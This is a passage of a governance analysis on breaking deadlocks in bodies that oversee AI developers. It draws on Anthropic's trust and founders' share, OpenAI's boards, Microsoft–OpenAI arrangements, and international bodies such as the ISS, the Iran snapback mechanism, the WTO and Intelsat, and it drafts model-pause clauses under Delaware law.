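The trust itself can have tied votes. Only four of its five trustee seats were filled in late October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

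Zinner reports that Anthropic's trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. If four trustees split evenly over a candidate for the fifth seat, it stays empty, and the number of trustees remains even. OpenAI's directors deadlocked over appointments in the same way in 2023.

Without a tie-break rule, any two of the four trustees of Anthropic's trust can stop the other two from choosing a director. The trust agreement may contain such a rule, but the agreement has been private. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported four days before Anthropic's first public filing that the trust's terms were still undisclosed.

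A deadlock among the trustees, who are meant to choose a majority of the board, could therefore increase the chief executive's power. If they tie over who should take the vacant board seat, it stays empty and the board keeps an even number of directors. Under the old charter, the chief executive would then have broken the board's ties, without any vote to give him that power.

The trust also cannot settle a disagreement on the board directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the registration statement gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. According to loops, Anthropic has to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. If the trustees object, they have to work through the directors they chose, and replace them if necessary.

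### The founders' single share

Anthropic's founders have a separate and quite different tie rule. At the listing, Anthropic issued a single Class F share to a company that seven Anthropic co-founders own. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to the shareholders generally, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry the other 49.9%. Many of Anthropic's business partners, including Amazon and Google, hold shares that normally have no vote.

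As Wise (2026) observes in *Anthropic IPO Live*, the founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so any four of the seven can control it. Seven people can't tie on a yes-or-no question if they all vote, but if one leaves, the remaining six can split three to three.

If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes support a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes also count in favor, and the proposal gets 60% of the total. In effect, the Class A shareholders make the decision. The founders still have some influence because each of them also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg.

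This rule avoids the main drawback of a casting vote because it gives no founder a permanent advantage. It also gives founders who want to keep control a reason to compromise, since they lose their majority on any question that divides them evenly. But if three of the six founders expect the public to agree with them, they would do better to hold out. The rule works because a large group of other voters can decide the question. Two equal owners of a joint venture have no such group, so they could not copy it.

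The Class F share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the founders remain at Anthropic. If exactly three remain, two of them could direct 50.1% of the vote. KSL reports that after the share lapses, the company's directors will divide into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms. Each election could then change only about a third of the board, which would make it harder for shareholders to end a board split quickly.

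The founders' share still can't break every deadlock, because it doesn't let them replace the four directors the trust elects. In a dispute with the trust, they need the employees, who hold special shares with votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In a serious dispute, Anthropic's employees could therefore have formal votes as well as the threat of resignation that OpenAI's employees used.

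Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, which in October 2026 had two members, Narasimhan and Liddell. If they disagree, the question would probably return to the full board, where the old charter let the chief executive break ties. A third member would let the committee settle disagreements by majority vote.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI has had its current structure since October 2025, when it finished turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. According to Fortune (2026), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of that company. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a veto over safety matters.

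The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the change on several conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model. Its chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, and at least one other Foundation director must also stay off the company's board.

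These conditions limit what directors may argue about, but they don't break ties. Two directors who care only about the mission can still disagree about how dangerous a model is. Under Delaware's default rule, a tied motion fails unless OpenAI's own rules provide otherwise. The consequences depend on which body is voting.

If the committee ties on whether to halt a release, the company can go ahead. A split committee is therefore weaker when it has to vote to stop a release than when the company needs its approval to proceed.

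If the Foundation's board ties, it can't fill an empty seat on the company's board or remove one of the company's directors. The Foundation is also unlikely to bring a fresh view to a dispute that has split the company's board, because the conditions let most of its directors sit on both boards, and people who disagree on one will probably disagree on the other. Directors who sit only on the Foundation's board could change the result, but only if there are enough of them.

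Vacancies on the Foundation's board may also be a weak point in the new structure. Whoever controls that board controls the appointment of the company's directors, and giving the safety committee a veto doesn't prevent another dispute over empty seats like the one in 2023.

### Companies with a controlling shareholder

A shareholder with most of the votes can usually end a board deadlock by replacing directors. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has long held a majority of its votes. SpaceX, which also develops AI, has two classes of shares that give its chief executive, Elon Musk, significant voting power, according to Webull.

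A tied board motion fails even when the company has a controlling shareholder, because shares don't carry votes in the boardroom. But the directors know that the shareholder can remove them, which probably settles many disputes before a vote. The power to remove directors also makes a court-appointed custodian unlikely in Delaware, because the shareholders can end the board's division themselves.

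The objection to a chief executive's tie-break is stronger when the chief executive is also the controlling shareholder. Anthropic's old rule let its chief executive decide only when the board was evenly split. As Meta's controlling shareholder, Zuckerberg could lose a board vote by a wide margin and still replace the directors who opposed him.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the two founders of Google, have long held a majority of shareholder votes in its parent company, Alphabet, but only when their votes are combined. If they disagreed about who should sit on the board, the other shareholders' votes would decide the election.

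## Preset outcomes in bodies shared by companies or states

When companies or governments share control of a body as equals, usually no shareholders above them can break a deadlock. They can rely only on the rules they agreed at the start and whatever each controls outside the body. Microsoft and OpenAI have tried such rules twice, in a board that reviewed models before release and in a panel that was to verify any claim of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Governments have tried them for longer, for a space station, sanctions and trade disputes.

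### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model that crossed one had to be reviewed before its first release or its use in further products. Staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, with outside evaluations where appropriate. The board reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4, and Microsoft then ran its own safety review of each product built on them.

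Microsoft's description of the review doesn't give the number of members from each company or a rule for disagreements, so it is unclear whether a split board would have blocked a release or left either company free to go ahead.

Microsoft's 2022 test of GPT-4 in India suggests that the written rule may not have mattered much. Microsoft ran the test through its Bing search engine on users who did not know they were using GPT-4. It went ahead without the joint board's clearance, and reportedly against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes a New Yorker investigation. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed it.

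OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes The New Yorker's account, in which an employee took Tasha McCauley aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Sam Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the missing review was "kind of completely ignored".

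If that account is right, OpenAI and Microsoft disagreed and Microsoft prevailed. OpenAI might have prevented this by keeping control of the model until the board had approved each use, because a right to approve a release is much weaker when the other company already has a working copy.

The joint board's decisions also reached OpenAI's directors secondhand. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes Altman telling them in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. According to Futurism, Mira Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board. Toner voted to dismiss Altman and Murati now runs another AI company, so neither is a neutral witness.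 But a joint body can easily avoid such disputes by sending its written decisions directly to the directors of both companies.

### A panel to decide whether AGI had arrived

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI long included a preset outcome under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and two companies with billions of dollars at stake could argue for years about whether OpenAI had met that definition.

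*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the two companies' attempts to define AGI. Under a 2023 agreement, reported a year later, OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Applying this test requires a forecast unless the systems have already earned that much, though it looks easier to check than the charter's definition because an accountant can count profits.

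In October 2025 OpenAI announced that the companies would have "an independent expert panel" verify any declaration of AGI. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* pointed out that OpenAI could therefore no longer make such a declaration by itself. The announcement's single sentence on the panel does not explain who would choose the experts, how many would have to agree or how long they could take.

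Those details would have mattered because Microsoft kept its rights until the panel confirmed AGI, so it stood to gain if the panel delayed or deadlocked. The contract limited this advantage for one set of rights, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft probably had a strong bargaining position when the two sides negotiated these terms. OpenAI was restructuring its for-profit arm, and a Microsoft executive testified that the restructuring needed Microsoft's approval, according to GeekWire.

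On February 27, 2026, the companies announced that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. Two months later, they changed most of the terms that depended on it (OpenAI, 2026).

| Subject | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Selling OpenAI's models through other cloud companies | Restricted until AGI | Allowed for all products |
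| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, whatever progress OpenAI makes, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 | Not mentioned |

Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. That seems right for the payments and the exclusive rights. The April announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, so it is less clear whether the panel could still end Microsoft's access to research methods before 2030.

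The companies thus replaced an event they might never agree on with dates that nobody can dispute. This works well when the disagreement is about money. It would not work for a safety threshold, because a rule that stops a release on a fixed date regardless of the model's test results would no longer protect anyone.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft limited how OpenAI could carry out another preset outcome in its charter. The charter describes a point at which OpenAI would stop competing with another AGI project and start helping it. For Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, preserving this commitment was his most important safety demand in the first deal with Microsoft. According to an account quoted by thezvi, he discovered as the deal was closing that Microsoft could block any merger. GeekWire found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that lists mergers among the decisions Microsoft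 had to approve. OpenAI could still have helped a rival in other ways, but a merger would have required consent from Microsoft, which stood to lose from it as an investor.

### The space station: consensus, then the chair

The governments of the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European countries signed the International Space Station's founding agreement in 1998. Article 7 makes consensus the goal and leaves the rules for what happens without it to separate memoranda between the space agencies. Under these memoranda, a Multilateral Coordination Board oversees how the partners run and use the station. If its members can't reach consensus in the time available, the chair, who comes from NASA, may decide.

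The deadline depends on the decision and isn't a fixed number of days. A dispute about next year's research plan can last for months, but one about a spacecraft due to launch on Saturday has to end before then. NASA can let time run out because its own official then makes the decision. The other agencies accepted this partly because the United States was paying for most of the station. They also have some protection, since the chair can't use this power to change each partner's rights under the memoranda.

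A separate rule in the crew's code of conduct covers emergencies in orbit. The station's commander may use "any reasonable and necessary means" to protect the crew and the station without waiting for the partners to meet, subject to direction from the flight director on the ground.

The chair's authority proved limited in practice in 2001, when the Russian space agency sold Dennis Tito, an American businessman, a trip to the International Space Station. NASA and the other partners objected that the station was still under construction and that he had not trained enough, but Russia insisted on flying him. On April 24, four days before the launch, the partners granted an exemption, on conditions that included an escort for Tito in the American part of the station. They later agreed on common standards for choosing visitors.

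NASA could formally have refused to compromise, but Tito flew on a Russian rocket to a station that needed Russian spacecraft. The partners might have been unable to enforce a formal decision against Russia without damaging the whole project. They accepted the compromise because each needed the others, and that dependence has since kept them working together through the war in Ukraine. Two AI developers that each own a complete copy of a model would not depend on each other in this way.

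If consultations fail, the governments may agree to conciliation, mediation or arbitration, but the founding agreement does not require them to. A partner can also leave on a year's notice.

### Iran: sanctions that return unless the Security Council votes

The governments that made the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran and six powers, did not trust one another. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and the United Nations Security Council lifted its sanctions. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the agreement, without Russia or China being able to veto the move.

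Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the agreement set out the steps.

| Step | Time allowed | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission of all the parties | 15 days, longer only by consensus | Any party can refer the issue to foreign ministers, and either side of the dispute can ask for an advisory board |
| Foreign ministers | 15 days, longer only by consensus | The issue returns to the Joint Commission |
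| Advisory board, with one member from each side and an independent third | 15 days for a non-binding opinion | The issue returns to the Joint Commission |
| Joint Commission considers the opinion | 5 days | The complaining party can notify the Security Council |
| Security Council | 30 days | The old sanctions return |

The procedure took 65 days from complaint to sanctions if the ministers and the advisory board worked at the same time, and 80 days if they worked one after the other. Iran could not obtain an extension by itself because extensions needed consensus.

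The last step is a reversed default, a rule under which a measure takes effect unless the body votes to stop it. The Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, and any of its five permanent members could veto a resolution to do so. Britain, France or the United States could therefore bring the sanctions back even if the other 14 members disagreed.

The United States was the first to try the procedure, notifying the Council in August 2020 that Iran was in breach. It had withdrawn from the nuclear agreement in May 2018, but argued that it could still use the procedure because the Council's resolution listed it as a participant. The procedure had deadlines for every step but no way to settle who was entitled to begin it. Thirteen of the 15 members objected, and the Council's president declined to act on the notice. The United States announced in September that the sanctions were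 back, and most other governments ignored the announcement.

Britain, France and Germany had a better claim in 2025 because they had never left the deal. The power to restore the sanctions was due to expire on October 18, so delay favored Iran. The three governments offered to extend that date if Iran resumed negotiations, gave inspectors access and accounted for its enriched uranium. They notified the Council on August 28. The 30-day process would then end before Russia took over the Council's presidency on October 1, and three weeks before the power expired.

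On September 19 the Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, with four members in favor, nine opposed and two abstaining. A Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the decision for six months failed by the same margin on September 26. The sanctions returned at the end of September 27, Greenwich time.

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto, so the same opinions would have produced the opposite result under an ordinary rule.

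| Rule | Motion | Votes in favor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary default | Restore the sanctions | 9 at most, with Russia and China opposed | Vetoed, so the sanctions stay lifted |
| Reversed default | Keep the sanctions lifted | 4 | Fails, so the sanctions return |

The reversed default worked as its drafters intended, but it did not persuade the losing side. Iran, Russia and China argued that the three European governments had broken their own promises and had not completed the earlier steps of the dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020. The European Union restored its sanctions within days, while Russia and China refused to recognize that the UN sanctions were back in force. The rule could settle what the Council had decided, but it could not make governments enforce the sanctions at their own ports and banks.

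The agreement had a different rule for inspections, which may be more useful for AI. If Iran refused to let international inspectors visit a suspicious site, the two sides had 14 days to resolve the dispute. The Joint Commission then had seven days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by the votes of five of its eight members, and Iran had three more days to comply. Critics thought these 24 days were long enough to hide some kinds of work, and an AI developer could delete or move a model much faster.

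The eight members were Iran, China, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union, so the five Western members together had the five votes needed to win. If the threshold was still five after the United States left, the other four needed a vote from Russia, China or Iran. A voting rule that relies on one camp having exactly enough votes can fail when one member leaves.

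### The World Trade Organization: automatic rulings, but no judges

Since 1995, a report by a panel of trade experts in a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute has taken effect unless every member government agrees to reject it. Under the older system, a report took effect only if every member accepted it, so the losing government could block it. Rejection now also requires the agreement of the government that won, so in practice adoption is automatic.

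Under the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, members must adopt a panel's report within 60 days of receiving it unless one side appeals. An appeal should normally take 60 days and never more than 90, and members then have 30 days to adopt the result. This worked fairly well for more than two decades. Governments that lost usually changed their policies eventually, though some took years.

Appeals in WTO disputes went to the Appellate Body, which had seven judges and needed three for each case. Appointing a judge required consensus, meaning that no member present formally objected. The United States complained that the judges exceeded their authority, missed the 90-day limit and stayed on cases after their terms had ended. From 2017 it blocked every appointment. On December 10, 2019, the terms of two of the last three judges expired, and the Appellate Body could no longer take new cases.

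This also undermined the automatic adoption of panel reports, because members can't adopt a report while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can now block the report by appealing to a court without judges, which in effect restores the veto that the 1995 rules took away. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after a panel ruled for the European Union in a dispute over exports of nickel ore.

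Most WTO members wanted to fill the seats, and about 130 repeatedly proposed starting the selection, but they couldn't settle the matter by vote. The WTO's founding agreement lets members vote when they can't reach consensus, but a footnote excludes decisions by the Dispute Settlement Body, which appoints the judges. Without that footnote, the majority could have asked for a vote, although forcing one against the United States might have led it to leave.

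In April 2020 some members, including the European Union and China, set up a substitute by agreeing to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators drawn from a pool of ten. Japan and Britain joined later. But the arrangement binds only governments that join, and neither the United States nor Indonesia has. In 2021 the European Union also changed its law so that it could retaliate against a government that appeals a case to a body that cannot hear it.

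The WTO's rules stop a losing member from blocking a ruling, but they let any single member block the appointment of the judges who make it. OpenAI's board had a similar weakness in 2023, when it had three empty seats. The WTO's weakness was worse in one respect, because its judges served fixed terms. The United States could keep objecting to appointments until those terms ran out, without having to win a vote or remove anybody.

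### Votes in proportion to contributions

A joint body can avoid some deadlocks by giving its members unequal votes. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a 2025 report from the research organization Forethought, draws lessons from Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications system. Intelsat weighted its members' votes by their stakes in the system.

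Intelsat's first rules date from 1964. The United States had 61% of the votes, the Western European countries had 30.5% between them, and Australia, Canada and Japan shared the other 8.5%. The United States could have won any simple majority vote alone, but for important decisions the votes in favor had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 percentage points. The United States therefore needed that much support from other members. Australia, Canada and Japan did not have enough votes to provide it, so the Europeans could block a decision if they voted together.

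The veto had a time limit for some of these decisions. After 60 days without a decision, the margin fell from 12.5 points to 8.5, the combined share of Australia, Canada and Japan. The Europeans could then delay a proposal but not block it if everyone else was in favor. This gave them a reason to bargain during the 60 days, and gave the United States a reason to listen to at least some of its partners. The disadvantage is that the United States could wait out the 60 days if it already had the support of Australia, Canada and Japan.

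Intelsat's permanent rules, in force from 1973, went further. No member of its board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and any excess was divided equally among the other members. The board tried to decide unanimously. If it could not, a proposal passed with the support of four members holding two thirds of the votes, or of all but three members whatever their share. A large member therefore needed at least three allies to block a proposal.

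Without such a cap, weighting votes by money can let one investor decide the result, as Microsoft's early rights at OpenAI show. According to GeekWire, major decisions needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so it alone could give or withhold that approval.

Suppose three AI developers set up a joint safety body and weight their votes by the computing power they contribute. A supplies 60%, B 25% and C 15%. With a simple majority, A can approve the release of its own models whatever the other two think. Under a 40% cap like Intelsat's, A's surplus of 20 points is split equally between the others, and the votes become 40, 35 and 25, so any two developers can outvote the third.

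The cap and the required majority have to be chosen together, though. If the same three developers also copied Intelsat's two-thirds threshold, A and B could pass a decision together with 75% of the votes, but A and C would fall short with 65%, as would B and C with 60%. A and B could each block any decision, and C's quarter of the votes would never affect the outcome.

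## Drafting preset outcomes for an AI board or joint safety body

No single preset outcome suits every decision, because some decisions can wait months and others must be made within hours. The table suggests outcomes for a five-member company board or joint safety body. The deadlines are starting points for a drafter to adjust and are not based on research.

| Decision | If nobody decides | Deadline | Who breaks the deadlock | Review | Reason |
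|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | It stays unreleased | 14 days after the test results arrive | A named expert, on whether the model passed the agreed tests | 30 days after a failed vote | The developer can release it later but cannot recall copies |
| Running a model after an incident | It keeps running, unless two members pause it | 72 hours from the pause | Three of the five members | When the pause ends | A fault can do harm within hours, but two members should not control a model for long |
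| Resuming after a longer halt | It stays offline | 14 days | A named expert, who checks the conditions for resuming | Every 14 days | A majority has already judged the model too dangerous to run |
| Removing a chief executive | The chief executive stays, but the board must approve every release | 30 days from the first vote | Directors without a conflict of interest, after an outside inquiry | Six months later | A mistaken dismissal is hard to reverse |
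| Filling a seat | The next person on a reserve list takes it | 60 days | Nobody, because the list is automatic | The next regular election | An empty seat can change which side has a majority |

For releases, the expert decides only whether the model passed the tests. If it did and the members are still split, perhaps because they disagree about whether the tests were hard enough, the release is postponed until the next review. Tests and models both change quickly, so members who deadlock over a release in March may have reason to vote again in April.

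A tied vote on dismissal suits the chief executive's supporters, so the table makes a tie less attractive by barring the chief executive from releasing a model without the board's approval until the board settles the matter. The inquiry comes before the final vote because OpenAI's directors skipped that step in 2023. Section 142 of the Delaware Code lets a company's bylaws set out how to fill a vacant office, so the bylaws can name an interim chief executive and a second choice who have both already agreed to serve.

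### Choosing between halting and continuing

To choose a default for a model that may be faulty, a board can compare the expected loss from running it with the cost of a halt. It should halt the model for *t* days if

*p* × *L* > *c* × *t*

Here *p* is the chance that continuing causes a loss of *L*, and *c* is the cost of each day offline. This example uses invented figures of $20 billion for *L*, $10 million for *c*, and seven days for the halt.

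| Chance of the loss | Expected loss from continuing | Cost of the halt | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 million | $70 million | Halt |
| 0.35% | $70 million | $70 million | Either |
| 0.2% | $40 million | $70 million | Continue |

The formula is valid only if a halt prevents the loss, which requires somebody to find and repair the fault in time. Suppose engineers have a 30% chance of doing so within the week, and the model otherwise goes back online unrepaired. With a 1% risk, the halt prevents an expected loss of only $60 million, which is less than the halt costs.

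Members will also disagree about the probability, and the formula doesn't specify how to combine their estimates. If five members put the probability at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%, the middle estimate gives an expected loss of $60 million, which favors continuing, while the average, 1.32%, gives $264 million, which favors halting.

A shorter halt makes agreement easier. Three days offline would cost $30 million, which is worth paying if the risk is above 0.15% and three days are enough to repair the fault. Four of the five members would then favor a three-day halt, while two would favor a full week.

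The result also depends on whose losses the board counts. If the developer expects to pay only $2 billion of the $20 billion, its expected loss from a 1% risk is $20 million, and it would keep the model running. A joint safety body's rules should require it to count the whole loss. Even then, the formula treats a 1% chance of losing $20 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $200 million, though a society that could easily recover from losing $200 million may not recover from losing $20 billion.

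Halting can be dangerous if people rely on the model for protection. Suppose hospitals use it to detect attacks on their computers, and a week without it carries a 1% chance of an attack that costs $15 billion. That adds an expected $150 million to the cost of the halt, bringing it to $220 million. Continuing is then the better choice even at a 1% risk. The board could avoid this choice by cutting off everyone except the hospitals, if its engineers have built a way to do that beforehand.

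The members should do these calculations when they write the rules. During an incident they will have less time and worse information, and each will know which estimate produces the answer they want.

### A short clause for five members

The following clause covers the second and third rows of the table, for a model that is already in use.

1. Any two members may pause a model for 72 hours by sending written notice to the other members, the arbiter and the engineer on duty. The notice must describe the suspected fault and the evidence for it. During a pause, only staff investigating the fault may run the model.
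2. Three members may extend the pause. They must list the conditions for resuming.
3. An extended pause ends when the arbiter confirms that the model meets those conditions, or when three members vote to end it. The members review it every 14 days.
4. Nobody may pause the same model again on the same facts.
5. The arbiter is the person named in the attached list, or the first available reserve. The arbiter answers technical questions within 24 hours, including whether facts are new.

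*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar sequence for an outside supervisor who can stop an AI developer. The supervisor could order a short emergency stop, only an independent body could extend it, and the developer would have the right to a fast appeal. Every override would be published with the reason and the name of the person responsible.

The clause requires fewer votes to start a pause than to extend one because members may be hard to reach. Suppose each of the five members has a 70% chance of answering within a few hours, independently of the others.

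| Votes needed | Chance that enough members answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 97% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 4 | 53% |

These figures are also invented, and they cover only whether people answer, not whether they agree. With these figures, a body that needed four votes to start a pause would fail almost half the time, even if everyone who answered voted for it.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) warn in *How to design an AI ethics board* that if the quorum or the required majority is too high, a board may be unable to adopt some decisions, which biases it towards inaction. Inaction can keep a model offline or in use, so a drafter should set a separate threshold for each row of the table.

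Notice periods need the same care. Schuett and colleagues report that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, requires two days' notice for a remote meeting, except when an emergency is imminent. Without that exception, the notice period would use up most of a 72-hour pause. They also advise against letting only the company call special meetings, because the board then couldn't respond properly to an emergency.

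### Trying the clause on difficult members

Suppose A and B pause a model at 9 a.m. on Monday, so the pause ends at 9 a.m. on Thursday unless a third member joins them. C agrees with them, but D and E want the model back online. If C is on a long flight and misses the vote, the pause ends even though three of the five members think it should continue.

Counting only the members present, as Meta's Oversight Board does, would not help here, because the vote would be 2–2. It could also let A and B extend the pause by two votes to one when two members were away. Giving each member an alternate with the same access to evidence would be better. The Delaware Code lets a board name other directors as alternates for absent or disqualified members of its committees. It has no similar rule for the full board, but it lets directors attend by phone.

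C might instead be available but have a conflict of interest, because C's bonus depends on the model's sales. If C can't vote, A and B need the support of D or E to extend the pause. C's recusal has the same effect as a vote against the extension, so a member who wants the model online can help end the pause by declaring a conflict. An alternate who doesn't share the conflict solves this problem too.

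A body without alternates could require a majority of the members who have no conflict. With one conflicted member, a five-member body would still need three votes, but with two it would need only two. Delaware uses a similar count when a company makes a deal with one of its own directors. A majority of the disinterested directors can protect the deal from challenge by approving it, even if they are too few for a quorum. If most directors have an interest in the deal, the approval has to come from a committee of at least two who do not.

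Conflicts of interest are harder to define on a joint safety body whose members work for rival developers. All of them may gain when a competitor's model goes offline, so excluding everyone with a commercial interest could leave nobody to vote. The rules could instead stop members from voting on their own employer's model and require the two members who start a pause to sign the evidence for it. Rivals could still pause a model in bad faith during its launch week. If a pause cost the developer $10 million a day, 72 hours would cost it $30 million. If the arbiter finds that the pause notice had no reasonable basis, the two members' employers should repay that cost.

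The clause fails most clearly when a member stalls. Suppose C privately wants the model online but does not want to vote for that openly. C asks for another analysis on Tuesday and a meeting with the engineers on Wednesday, and has still not voted when the pause ends on Thursday. A deadline alone doesn't stop this, because C wins when time runs out. Two more sentences would help:

6. The vote on extending a pause takes place 60 hours after the notice, and no request for information postpones it.
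7. If the arbiter confirms the suspected fault before the pause ends, the pause continues until the arbiter confirms a repair or three members vote to end it.

The arbiter receives the notice on Monday morning and has to answer by Tuesday morning. If the arbiter confirms the fault, C can no longer restart the model by doing nothing. C, D and E can still outvote the other two, but they have to vote on the record to run a model with a confirmed fault. This is a reversed default, like the one in the Iran nuclear agreement, but it applies only after someone outside the dispute has checked the evidence.

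A can stall too. After three members extend the pause, A might call every repair inadequate, hoping that the model never returns. The third sentence of the clause lets the arbiter end the pause without A's consent, but only if the conditions are specific enough to test, such as "The model refuses all 200 of the listed requests".

A and B may also try to start a new pause each time one ends. A widely used model gets new bug reports every day, so they could always find something that was not in the last notice. The arbiter should treat facts as new only if they show a different fault, or much greater harm from the old one. The body may also want to limit how often A and B can pause a model without a third member's support, such as to twice every three months.

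### What Delaware directors can promise in advance

Delaware law restricts clauses like this, which take decisions away from directors. Section 141(a) puts the board in charge unless the corporation law or the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter can therefore assign a board power to someone else.

A dispute over Moelis & Company, an investment bank, made the limits much clearer. In 2014, around the time it went public, the bank agreed that its board would need approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 kinds of action, including adopting the annual budget, issuing preferred shares and appointing or removing senior officers. In 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery held these approval rights invalid, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* (2024) explains. The court found that the agreement left the directors with too little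 authority and that its terms were not in the charter.

Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers*. A corporation can now promise its current or prospective shareholders by contract that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with somebody's consent. It can also promise that its directors will act in a certain way. A court will not enforce a promise that conflicts with the corporation's charter, or that would be illegal even if it were in the charter.

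In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling without deciding whether the agreement had violated section 141(a). According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026), the court held that the terms were at most "voidable", meaning they applied until somebody challenged them successfully. The shareholder had sued nine years after the bank adopted them, and the usual limit is three. Someone can still challenge how a company later uses a clause in particular circumstances, so the first real pause might lead to a lawsuit even if nobody had objected to the clause for years.

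In June, the judge who wrote the 2024 ruling said in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026) that putting a restriction in the charter solves the section 141(a) problem. He also read the Supreme Court's decision as allowing a charter to adjust directors' fiduciary duties, their legal duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void* (2026) notes, however, that he expected the decision's effect on other section 141(a) disputes to be less predictable.

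The charter is therefore the safest place for the five-member clause, especially its first sentence, which lets two of the five directors pause a model. Section 141(b) lets the charter or bylaws require more votes than Delaware's default majority but does not mention fewer, so the two directors' power would have to come from a charter provision under section 141(a). A joint safety body that Delaware treats as a nonstock corporation, meaning one without shares, has more freedom because section 141(j) lets its charter replace the usual rules for running a board.

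A contract under section 122(18) is quicker to arrange than a charter amendment, but it has to be with shareholders, so a testing institute or rival developer that owns no shares can't rely on that section. Section 122(11) lets a corporation join an "association of any kind" and share control with others, which probably permits membership of a joint safety body. But unlike section 122(18), it does not expressly override section 141(a). The company could put the body's powers in its charter, or issue the body a share and sign the contract with it as a shareholder.

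Two developers that own a joint venture may have another option if it qualifies as a "close corporation", a form for companies with few shareholders. Under Justia's *§ 350. Agreements restricting discretion of directors* (2023), shareholders with a majority of the votes can agree in writing to restrict the directors' powers. Those shareholders then take on the directors' liability for the decisions they control. An owner that insists on keeping a faulty model online would therefore be responsible for that choice.

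Directors can't avoid these steps by signing a decision now that takes effect in an emergency. Section 141(f) lets them consent in advance to an action triggered by a later event, but every director has to sign, the event must happen within 60 days, and any director can withdraw consent before it does.

Even a charter provision has limits:

- The shareholders can replace the directors or, together with the board, amend the charter. The charter can make an amendment harder by requiring a large majority or the consent of a particular class of shares, but it can't rule amendments out.
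- A director who extends a pause to help a rival company, or ends one for personal gain, is still disloyal. The clause determines how many votes the members need and does not excuse the reasons for them.
- The company's lawyers may ask for a "fiduciary out", a sentence that lets the board ignore the clause when its legal duties require.

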